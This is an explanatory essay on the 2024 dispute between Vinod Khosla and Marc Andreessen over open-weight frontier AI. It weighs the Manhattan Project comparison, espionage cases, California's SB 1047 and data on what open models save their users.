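# Vinod Khosla versus Marc Andreessen on open-sourcing frontier AI

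## The exchange on X in March 2024

Over the first weekend of March 2024, the American venture capitalists Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen argued on the social network X over whether the most capable AI systems should be openly available. Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued that publishing such systems would hand them to China. Andreessen argued that restricting them would leave the technology to a few large companies under government protection. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, sided with Andreessen. The posts were short and often rude. The question became more pressing in 2026, when Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came close to the best American systems.

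### What "open" means here

A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run or modify the model. Developers release an open-weight model by posting its weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall the copies. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights and sells access through an app or a programming interface. In March 2024, Meta's Llama was open-weight, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were closed, as Wright (2024) explained in *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief* two weeks after the quarrel.

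Khosla and Andreessen used the term "open source", which comes from software, where it means that anyone may read, change and pass on a program's code. Companies that publish a model's weights often withhold its training data and training code, so their releases are less open than the term implies. Khosla was mainly worried about frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, which he called "state of the art".

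Even if a model's weights are private, a developer can reproduce some of its abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on its outputs. The 2024 posts focused on publication and theft, and distillation is more relevant to what came later.

### The three men and their interests

Khosla co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems. *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact* (Albergotti, 2024) credits him with pioneering open-source software there. His firm, Khosla Ventures, put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI capped its investors' returns because a non-profit controlled the company, but the cap was generous. In an on-stage interview in November 2023, included in *Two Titans on the Future of AI* (Newcomer, 2023), Khosla spoke of making $5 billion on the stake.

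He has explained the bet in two ways. In that interview he said he thought highly of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and had believed for years that AI could replace nearly all human expertise. He added that he could lose only what he invested, while a win would return it a hundredfold. Later, when Bloomberg asked him about a lawsuit against OpenAI, he said his "original reason to invest" was the need for a source of AI outside China, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI-Microsoft relationship*. Both can be true, but he didn't mention China in the earlier explanation, and he gave the patriotic one while publicly defending the company.

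Andreessen was no more disinterested than Khosla. He co-founded the browser company Netscape and then the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, many of which would rather build on a free model than rent one from a competitor. The firm also backs Mistral, a French developer of open models, as StationLM's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw* notes. Andreessen also sat on Meta's board, which Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) cited in criticizing his dismissal of corporate ethics teams.

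LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, the closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize in computer science, worked for Meta, the company with the most to gain from open models. The Decoder suggested that Meta might have wanted Llama to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, as Android is for phones, and to earn its money on services around it. It added that a researcher of his standing could choose his employer, so his statements should reflect his own beliefs. LeCun's own later account, reported in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, is consistent with this. In 2026, after leaving Meta, he recalled that its leaders had debated weekly whether to open Llama 2, and that he was among those who argued hardest for release until Mark Zuckerberg agreed.

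The Decoder rated Llama 2, the best-known open model in March 2024, at about the level of GPT-3.5, a generation behind OpenAI's GPT-4. It expected Llama 2's successor to catch up with GPT-4. Khosla and Andreessen were therefore arguing about the open release of a frontier model, which had not yet happened.

### The posts in order

The exchange was triggered by a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left in 2018, filed against the company and Altman at the end of February 2024. He alleged breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair business practices, arguing that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had broken its founding promise to put humanity's benefit before profit. Quartz reported that he also asked the court to make OpenAI open its research and technology to the public. That demand turned a quarrel among founders and investors into one about open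 source.

On Saturday 2 March, Khosla wrote that Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI "feels like a bit of sour grapes" from someone who had not stayed committed and now had a rival company, and added, "if you can't innovate, litigate". Newcomer's *New Partners at Khosla Ventures + Vinod Khosla Scraps on X* (2024) dates the start of the fight to this post. Another investor, Jason Calacanis, objected that Musk, as a founder, could hardly have got in too late, and Musk replied that Khosla "doesn't know what he is talking about". Free Press Journal's *Indian American Billionaire Calls Elon Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit A Case Of Sour* recounts that Khosla then accused Musk of withholding promised money because he wanted control and hoped to fold OpenAI's work into Tesla.

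OpenAI told much the same story within days and published old emails to support it. In one of them, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, told Musk that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". In *AI #54*, the blogger thezvi supported OpenAI's staying closed but called this "a pretty rich use of the word 'open.'" The litigation continued for two years. Just before trial in April 2026, Musk's lawyers dropped 24 of 26 claims, keeping unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026).

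Andreessen joined the exchange by replying to a different post, in which Khosla had written that he fully supported Altman and that the lawsuits were "a massive distraction from the goals of getting to AGI and its benefits". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks.) Andreessen did not address the lawsuits and instead wrote, "Vinod is lobbying to ban open source." *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) begins its account of the debate with Khosla's post.

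Khosla replied the same day, "[W]ould you open source the manhattan project?", referring to the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. He said AI was "more serious for national security" and that the country was fighting a "tech economic war with China" that it had to win. He added that patriotism meant exactly that, "not slogans".

On Sunday 3 March, Andreessen discussed the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons at length. If AI really were the bomb, he wrote, labs such as OpenAI ought to have wartime security, but they had nothing of the kind. He concluded that "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized." He made the irony clear in a second post. "Of course every part of this is absurd," he wrote. "AI isn't nukes, it's math". He added that companies and open-source communities of any size should be free to work on AI, and that the government should not nationalize AI companies,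 openly or in effect. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, reads the first post as mockery of OpenAI's turn to secrecy and of people like Khosla, whom Andreessen called "AI authoritarians". Musk took the security point seriously and remarked that it "would certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP".

LeCun had joined the thread by Monday. "No one is asking for closed-source AI to be banned," he wrote, but some people were "heavily lobbying governments" in many countries to outlaw or restrict open-source AI. He said some of them cited military and economic security, and others "the fantasy of existential risk", the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Khosla was among those who cited security. The previous December, he had called the danger of sentient AI killing everyone "not worthy of conversation" (Robison, 2023, *Legendary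 Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk of sentient*).

By 4 March the two investors had moved on to alignment, which in this thread meant whose values and principles an AI model should follow. Khosla wondered which groups would decide. Andreessen suggested it would be "crazed activist lunatics" at a few giant technology companies in Northern California and Washington State. Confino counts this as common ground, and both men were suspicious of who would decide, but for Andreessen this was also an argument for openness. The developer of a closed model sets its values for every user, whereas anyone with the weights can retrain an open one.

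### Was Khosla lobbying for a ban?

Before March 2024, Khosla had publicly opposed open-sourcing AI and had talked to officials in Washington about AI policy, but the public record from that time does not show him asking them for a ban.

At the Cerebral Valley AI Summit on 15 November 2023, the journalist Eric Newcomer asked Khosla where he stood on open source, and Khosla said he was "very much against" it in AI. He first cited his background in open source, saying that Sun had opened up its file-sharing system NFS in the 1980s and that his firm had been the first investor in GitLab, an open-source company. But he said America was in a race with China and open models would help China. He thought slowing China down "by six months or a year" would be "good for America".

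In the same interview, Khosla said he had "spent plenty of time in DC talking to everybody", but the subject at that point was regulation, and he wanted less of it. He had just written a blog post against rules that would slow American AI, and he was glad that President Biden's executive order of that autumn had taken the concern into account. The post is probably *What is at stake in this AI based techno-economic war*, an undated essay on his firm's site. In it he asks for a bill to bring in foreign talent, strong export controls, and a bar on foreign companies opening AI research offices in the United States, but he does not mention open source.

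At a Stanford event, Khosla warned that open-sourcing lets foreign nations benefit from a technology without contributing anything of their own. He also discussed his part in the Hill and Valley Forum, an alliance of lawmakers and Silicon Valley executives critical of China. *Vinod Khosla Shares Insights Into Future of Sino-American Tech Competition*, an undated report from Stanford's APARC, says he praised the forum as a bipartisan place to assess American competitiveness. Open source probably came up in private conversations with this group, but this is a guess, and Andreessen gave no evidence about such conversations in his one-line accusation.

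Khosla came closest to proposing a legal rule during the exchange, when he wrote after Andreessen's accusation that national cyber protection "should be given and required" for all state-of-the-art AI. If that requirement covered model weights, it would rule out open-weight releases at the frontier, because a developer cannot guard weights against foreign theft and also post them on the internet. Khosla did not spell this out, and he may have been thinking only of OpenAI and its closed competitors. Andreessen's charge was therefore a fair guess at where the position led, but a poor description of what Khosla had publicly asked for.

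It was also too broad. In the Bloomberg interview about Musk's suit, Khosla said he was "still a big fan of open source in almost all other areas", including AI below the state of the art, according to CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI competition with China*. Taken literally, that exception would have covered Llama 2. He had made no such exception in November, so either he narrowed his view over the winter or he had spoken imprecisely on stage.

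Andreessen had made this kind of accusation before. In July 2023 he said on a podcast that big companies "basically want a government-protected cartel", with rules so burdensome that an AI business would need fleets of lawyers, as Fortune (2023) reported. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules so that smaller rivals cannot meet them. Companies on both sides were lobbying by the end of that year, according to The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023), which also quotes LeCun's worry that doomsday talk was helping people who wanted to ban open-source research. Khosla, who had a stake in OpenAI and friends in Congress, fitted Andreessen's description.

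LeCun did not think that money explained Khosla's position. In another round of the argument, on 12 May 2024, he wrote that Khosla could clearly profit from a closed approach but was "genuinely worried about China getting its hands on it", a worry LeCun called misguided (Moomoo reproduces the post). His view of Khosla's motives carries some weight because he was an opponent. Khosla has also been consistent. *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president* (Gordon, 2026) quotes him in its headline as still saying "We are in a techno-economic war" in March 2026. This consistency does little to show whether conviction or money drove him, since both favored the same position throughout.

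### Where they agreed

Neither man wanted AI slowed down or argued that the main danger lay in the systems themselves. Khosla wrote that state-of-the-art AI should not be slowed because enemy states were an "orders of magnitude bigger danger". He had told Bloomberg in May 2023, in an interview carried by Stars and Stripes (2023), that the United States must not ease off. Andreessen dismissed fears about AI as a "ginned-up moral panic" of the sort that greets every important technology.

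Both also treated China as the rival. Khosla said so outright, while Andreessen adopted the premise only "for discussion". But when the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer on 6 March with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies based in China, Andreessen reposted his own warning about Chinese spying beside the news, as if it had come true. Thezvi complained that he was claiming credit for exaggerations he had written as satire. Even if Thezvi was right, the repost suggests that Andreessen took the rivalry seriously.

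Khosla and Andreessen agreed less about security than Confino's account suggests. Confino writes that Khosla agreed with Musk and Andreessen that the top labs needed more rigorous protection, with government help if necessary. Andreessen did think the labs leaked, but he had described wartime security to ridicule the comparison with the atomic bomb. Khosla wanted the government to provide the protection and make it compulsory, while Andreessen, according to Hetzner, did not want the government to step in at all.

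## The Manhattan Project comparison and the argument from China

Khosla's question about the Manhattan Project stood for a longer argument, which he spelled out over the next two years. In May 2024 he took it to the Hill and Valley Forum, where he appeared with Senator Todd Young of Indiana. The notes to Upstream's *AI in the Techno-Economic War with China* (2024), a recording of the session, compare AI to an atomic bomb and ask the same question again. His fullest account of the rivalry is an essay of September 2024, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*. It does not discuss open weights, but together with his interviews it gives an argument of this form:

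1. The country that leads in AI will gain economic power, and with it political power.
2. The United States leads.
3. Publishing the weights of a frontier model would hand that lead to China.
4. American developers should therefore keep frontier weights to themselves.

### AI leadership and political power

Weapons play a smaller part in the essay than the talk of atomic bombs suggests. Khosla mentions cyber warfare and killer robots, but he also expects influence to come from things like "free doctors for the planet, and free tutors". He thinks the country that can supply these to Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America will grow rich and then spread its political system. He made the same point in March 2026, saying that the winner in AI would win "the race for economic power and influence globally", Gordon reports.

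This is a forecast, and Khosla supports it mainly by pointing to China's ambitions, citing a five-year plan that he reads as a declaration of intent to win in AI and 5G. Even if he is right, that may not be a reason to favor closed models, because a free model that anyone can adapt could spread further than one sold by subscription. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made this argument in a talk at Columbia Business School. He said models encode values, so whoever leads in open source will have outsized influence on culture around the world.

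Khosla ranks losing to China above the other dangers of AI. In his slides of May 2025, which share the essay's title, he lists existential risk, AI supremacy and China, and concludes that "china is the biggest risk". Another slide reads, "who's scarier, zuck or xi?" He dismisses treaties because nobody could verify how a country uses AI, and he opposes slowing down. That leaves him few ways to protect an American lead apart from export controls and keeping the technology at home.

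The weakest step is the claim that publication gives the lead away. A released model lets Chinese companies catch up with that model, but its developer still has whatever it is training next, so China would still trail, though by less. How much the gap narrows depends on the model's age at release and on whether Chinese labs would soon have matched it anyway, as LeCun believed. Khosla's own hope of slowing China by up to a year is much more modest than his talk of war suggests, and easier to defend.

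### How far Khosla would take it

In October 2024 Khosla told Albergotti that his objection to open-sourcing AI covered "only state-of-the-art models". He applied this to the Middle East as well as China. He thought a data center there was probably fine, but sending technology still in development was not.

In practice such a rule would delay the release of a model's weights, since it would stop applying once better models had overtaken that one. Khosla has not said how far behind the frontier a model must be, or whose models define the frontier. If a Chinese company has already released the weights of an equally good model, withholding the American one keeps little from China. This later became a practical question with Kimi K3.

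Khosla also largely settled the quarrel over lobbying in an interview published in December 2024, *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen* (Joaquin, 2024). Asked about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who in June 2024 had urged the government to treat AI as a military secret, Khosla said, "I was lobbying to ban open-sourcing state-of-the-art AI models". He had talked to the CIA, a national security adviser and "a lot of senators". He gave no dates, but said he had started long before the recent discussions. Andreessen's accusation was therefore close to the truth about frontier models, though not about open source in general.

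In the same interview, Khosla said of the Chinese, "I'd prefer it if they published their research and we didn't." But he also thought open-source AI might coexist with security concerns if there were checks like the one on OpenAI's latest model, which the company had delayed by a month or two so that national security officials could vet it.

### Andreessen's reply

Andreessen answered on 3 March 2024 with a reductio ad absurdum, accepting the comparison to show that it leads to a ridiculous conclusion. If AI is now like atomic technology in 1943, he wrote, and the danger is the Chinese Communist Party getting hold of it, then OpenAI needs the security of the Manhattan Project. Confino quotes him as saying this would require a "rigorous security vetting and clearance process", "constant internal surveillance" and hardened buildings with armed guards day and night.

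Andreessen added that, as things stood, Chinese agents could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops, and he assumed that China was already "getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". He based his mock call to nationalize OpenAI on this. He thought that conclusion absurd, so he rejected the comparison with the Manhattan Project and called AI "math".

Andreessen's post is an effective argument against a company that stops publishing in the name of national security but protects its work no better than an ordinary software firm does. If China copied everything each night, secrecy would keep the research only from American academics, startups and allies. Khosla responded to this argument by calling for compulsory protection.

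Weak security is still no reason to publish, because a company can improve its security. Thieves need time and may fail or get only part of what they want, whereas a public release gives every government the complete weights on the first day. Publication would give China nothing new only if China already had everything, which Andreessen offered as "my own assumption", without evidence.

He also moves too quickly from poor security to nationalization. Governments can impose security rules on private companies without owning them, and the Manhattan Project itself relied on private contractors such as DuPont, which built and ran the reactors at Hanford that made plutonium.

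Calling AI "math" doesn't settle much either. In AWG's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz recalls telling a White House official during the Biden administration that regulating models meant regulating math. The official replied that the government could do that, and had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s. This is Horowitz's account of a private meeting, and he was appalled by the answer. But the official had a point, because the case for restricting knowledge depends on what people can do with it, whether or not it is math.

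Andreessen has a separate security argument for openness. "It is really hard to do security without open source," he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in a conversation excerpted in *Andreessen on Open Source AI* (2024). He was referring to an old dispute over whether software is safer when its code is hidden or when it is open and more people can find and repair its flaws. That dispute is about how well software resists attack, so it has little bearing on whether a rival benefits from having the software. It also applies poorly to weights, which nobody can read line by line like code.

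### What the Soviets stole

The Manhattan Project leaked secrets despite its guards and vetting. Hetzner, explaining Andreessen's point, imagined secrets reaching Beijing through "a modern-day Rosenberg couple". Julius Rosenberg was a Soviet spy in New York whose brother-in-law, David Greenglass, worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, Greenglass sent him a crude sketch and twelve pages of notes on the implosion bomb in mid-1945. This type of bomb uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. The physicist Philip Morrison later argued that a Greenglass sketch shown at the Rosenberg trial was childlike and of little value to the Soviets, though a judge found that it revealed the basic principle.

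Klaus Fuchs was a much better source. He was a German physicist who had fled to Britain. According to *Spies*, a history page from Los Alamos, he worked on implosion at the laboratory and gave a Soviet courier sketches of Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb. Theodore Hall also spied there, and *Oscar Seborer*, a later paper from Los Alamos, examines another spy.

Horowitz told AWG that classification "didn't do anything positive" because the Soviets got the bomb "part for part", including the trigger mechanism. He is roughly right about the design, since the first Soviet bomb closely followed Fat Man. But the Soviet Union did not test it until August 1949, four years after Nagasaki.

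It is hard to say how much time espionage saved the Soviets. Lavrenty Beria, who ran their project, distrusted the stolen data and used it to check his own scientists' work. The supply of uranium largely set the pace. The American monopoly lasted four years, far longer than the delay Khosla hoped for, but if uranium was the main obstacle, secrecy about the design may have done little to prolong it. The history supports controls on scarce materials, whose nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, more than it supports secrecy.

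### What Washington published

The US government did publish some information about the Manhattan Project, although Khosla meant his question rhetorically. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official account by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and explained the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction, according to the Nuclear Museum. Smyth's recollections, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, say that President Truman made the final decision to release the report on the advice of officials including General Leslie Groves, the project's commander.

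Smyth gave a democratic reason for publishing the report, formally titled *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. He wrote in the preface that citizens are responsible for national policy and can decide wisely "only if they are informed". He did not expect the average citizen to follow the physics, so he wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain it to others.

The *Smyth Report* (1945) was also selective. Groves warned in his foreword that military security limited what it could include, and implosion remained secret. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had not worked on the bomb, held seminars to work out the physics behind the report and submitted a book in 1946. Security concerns delayed it until 1948, and the group agreed to drop its discussion of implosion, as the child of one member recalled in Princeton Alumni Weekly. Secrecy about nuclear science had begun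 before the bomb project was properly under way. Glenn Seaborg's team discovered plutonium in December 1940 and wrote to a physics journal, but the details did not appear until after the war, according to Bernstein in *Secrets*.

Even this limited account was useful to the Soviets, who quickly translated it and compared its editions closely enough to notice differences. Some critics at the time thought the government had protected the wrong things, because anyone guided by the broad outline would discover the details.

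The Smyth Report is a precedent for publishing the general science while withholding the working design, which is closer to Khosla's position than to Andreessen's. Companies that release open weights often do almost the opposite, giving away a working product while withholding much of the information about how to make one.

### How a model differs from a bomb

Someone who knows how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing those takes enormous industrial plants. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original. In this respect, losing the weights is worse than losing a bomb design, because the thief gets the finished product.

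Secrecy was also easier to enforce in 1943, and successful secrecy achieved more, because the American bomb was a single government project in wartime. Today several companies in the United States, China and elsewhere train advanced models, and each decides what to release. If OpenAI keeps its weights private, Meta can still publish its own, and an American ban would not bind a Chinese company.

Private ownership raises another problem, which Torenberg (2026) explored in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published on the website of Andreessen's own firm. He imagines a company that invents the atomic bomb and lets President Truman use it only on the company's conditions. His target was Anthropic, then in a dispute with the American government over military use of its Claude models. He argues that if AI is as powerful as Anthropic believes, critics of government control must explain why anyone else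 deserves that power. Torenberg was not writing about open weights, and his argument depends on Anthropic being right about AI's power. But anyone who accepts the argument will find it hard to defend posting such a system's weights online, where nobody controls them.

Unlike a bomb, an AI model is also useful for medicine, teaching and writing software. Keeping its weights secret therefore hurts everyone who would have built something with them, while keeping bomb designs secret does the public little harm. Khosla partly accepts this difference. While arguing against fears of human extinction in his 2024 essay, he called the nuclear analogy "somewhat misplaced", because nuclear weapons have "immediate and clear destructive potential" and AI is a tool that people can guide. He therefore uses the bomb comparison to show how valuable AI would be to a rival, and drops it when others use it to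 show how dangerous AI is. The two positions are compatible. But if AI's value lies largely in cheap doctors and tutors, it looks more like an important industrial secret than a bomb, and governments do not usually forbid companies to give such secrets away.

### What a rival gets from the weights

A Chinese company with the weights of an American frontier model could adapt the model for military use, remove its safeguards, and generate as much text as it wanted to train its own models. The developer could not cut off the company's access, and the company would save the cost of the original training.

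A company that only downloads a model's weights would not get the training data, the training code or the engineers' experience. The weights are the result of training and contain little information about the methods that produced them or the experiments that failed. The company would still have to learn how to build a better model.

Anyone who downloads a large model's weights still needs a lot of specialized hardware to serve many users, and usually much more to train a successor. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since late 2022, though Gordon notes that this may have pushed Chinese companies to develop their own. The shortage of chips limits what China can do with a downloaded model, but it also makes the download more valuable, because someone else has already done the training.

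Others can copy some of a closed model's abilities too. Khosla told Albergotti that some models "can be reverse engineered" and others cannot. He said that OpenAI's new reasoning model would not show users how it had reached a conclusion, because the explanation might contain hints about the technology. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, was later accused of using distillation, which exploits a similar weakness.

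### Theft from AI companies

The best-known recent prosecution for AI theft is the case against Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose arrest Andreessen treated as a vindication. *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024) reported the first four charges, all for trade secret theft. From May 2022 to April 2023, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*.

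According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said the material covered the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models, including chip blueprints. An open-weight release leaves out this kind of knowledge, so a company could lose it to a thief whether or not it released its weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes a description of the crime as "a calculated breach of trust". On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would. He upheld the theft convictions but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized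 and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

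The case supports part of what Andreessen alleged. If a disorganized thief could copy Google's secrets for almost a year, a competent intelligence service could probably do better. But theft by one Google engineer is poor evidence that China had penetrated every American lab, and the judge found no adequate proof that Ding knew he was helping Beijing. Convictions include only thieves who were caught, so we cannot tell from them how much else has leaked.

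Horowitz's firm, a16z, went further in April 2026. Its summary of his remarks, *Ben Horowitz* (2026), claims that secrecy "was always a delusion" because of the number of Chinese citizens working at Google and OpenAI. The wording is the firm's and may be stronger than his own. The summary cites no thefts, and nationality is a poor guide to who will spy. Ding is a Chinese national, but Fuchs was a German refugee who came to Los Alamos with the British, and Greenglass was from Brooklyn. The claim also fits poorly with Gordon's description, a month earlier, of Chinese models as approaching the performance of the leading American ones. If China had been copying the American weights every night, its models would already have been as good.

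## The argument from competition and innovation

Andreessen and LeCun also argued that restricting open models would do harm within the United States by leaving a few companies in control of AI and cutting off people who build on free models. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had made this case to a Senate forum on AI risk three months before the quarrel on X. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he named three great risks of the AI era: alarmism, a prohibition of open source, and regulation that would make America lose its lead. He wrote that a prohibition would shut out academics, make software less secure and let large companies set the rules.

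### Regulatory capture

A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and paperwork over far more revenue than a startup can, so even a rule that treats everyone alike may favor the large company. Casado expected "incumbent behemoths" to exploit any licensing system for AI. Andreessen went further and said the big companies wanted such rules. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, offered some evidence about both what regulation does and who asks for it.

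State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February. It would have required developers of very large models to protect the models from theft during training and to be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Developers would also have had to write a safety policy giving "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a chemical weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and Wiener later added a requirement that the computing power cost over $100 million. Meta's Llama 3.1, then the most powerful open-weight model, had used less than half that many operations.

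Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Senator Scott Wiener its objections to the bill on 2 August. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups would need expensive outside counsel. He thought the $100 million threshold gave startups little protection, because many had raised more than that to train their models. But a startup can raise $100 million without spending it all on computing for one model, and few people would call a company that does spend that much small. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* notes that the bill placed duties only on developers using very large and costly amounts of computing power, and exempted small startups and academics. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* points out that the bill would also have created a public computing cluster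 to give startups and researchers cheap access.

If the biggest companies had wanted SB 1047 as a barrier to rivals, we would expect them to have supported it. But OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter headed "OPPOSE". The trade association TechNet and the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back, also opposed the bill, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Wiener said that big tech companies had "not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly". The Nation (2024) reported that Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, endorsed it, according to Hetzner (2024), but xAI was a newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI.

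OpenAI did want some regulation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued for federal rules in place of state ones, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported Wiener's reply that the letter did not criticize "a single provision of the bill". A company that hopes to influence one national regulator might well fight a state law, so OpenAI's opposition does not show that it had no interest in favorable rules. But the theory of capture explains nothing if both support and opposition count as signs of it, so this case weakens Andreessen's claim about motives.

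His worry about the bill's effects is better supported. The bill's duties extended to versions of a model that other people had fine-tuned, or trained further on new data. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with bombs or cyberattacks, and fine-tuning can easily undo this. Meta could have had to give assurances about altered copies it did not control. Understanding AI concluded that the only way to comply might be to withhold the weights. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* quotes Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who also objected to liability for "downstream use".

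Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger behind thezvi, told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped such releases, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". Whether this is a reasonable answer depends on whether the model really could help someone cause mass casualties. Startups would have lost out either way, despite their exemption, because many build on models they could never afford to train.

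Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after what *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) called an intense lobbying campaign by the industry, so nobody knows whether Meta would have stopped publishing its largest models. Senator Scott Wiener said his next bill, SB 53, wrote into law safety commitments that companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. A law based on large companies' existing practices comes closer to what Andreessen warned about, though those practices may still be good.

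### What startups and researchers gain

Casado told the Senate that academics often lack the money and computing power to build large models, and would be excluded from the field without open ones. This is hard to dispute, and researchers also need the weights to study a model from the inside. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, made a similar point about startups in July 2024, saying that open-weight models let "more small players" bring ideas to market.

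*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) provides the best early measurement of how much open models save their users. Nagle and Yue collected daily usage and prices from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models, and matched them with the models' scores on standard tests. OpenRouter counts usage in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each roughly a word long.

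Open models cost $0.23 per million tokens on average, 87 percent less than the $1.86 for closed ones. Nagle and Yue attribute most of this difference to competition. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5, while 16 companies ran DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and had to compete on price. The open models in use scored about 90 percent as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. An open model took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed model on that test in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

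Even so, closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens and earned 96 percent of the revenue. Nagle and Yue simulated what would happen if users of a closed model switched whenever an open one was cheaper and scored better on a test. In the simulation, average prices fell by about 70 percent, which they scaled up to savings of $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. They assumed that OpenRouter, with about 1 percent of the market, was typical of the rest, and they left out other reasons for staying with a closed model, such as the trouble of switching or distrust of Chinese developers. Because the savings are hypothetical, they do not show that startups depend on open models.

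Nagle and Yue also ran the reverse comparison, which is a better test of Casado's claim. If open models had vanished and their users had moved to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality, total spending on OpenRouter would have risen by 1.0 to 3.5 percent. Because open models accounted for only about 4 percent of spending, their users' own bills would have risen by somewhere between a quarter and four-fifths.

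The true cost of losing open models would probably be higher. The calculation holds closed models' prices constant, although Nagle and Yue think cheap open models help keep them down. It also omits fine-tuned models and models people run on their own machines, where open weights are hardest to replace. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy and the ability to modify a model among the reasons for adopting open models, and reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts over two million.

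Use of open models has grown quickly since then. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues analyzed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that open models' share had reached about a third by late 2025. Vercel, which runs a similar service for companies' applications, reported in *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) that open models' share of tokens rose from 11 percent in April 2026 to 29 percent in June. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reported that the share was 36 percent in July, and that open models' share of spending more than doubled to nearly 9 percent.

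Both services attract developers who like to compare models, so these shares are probably higher than in the overall market. A minority of customers also accounts for much of the traffic. In June, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was using an open-weight model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Still, companies would not run that much of their work on models they found useless, and Casado's claim looks stronger in 2026 than it did in Nagle and Yue's data.

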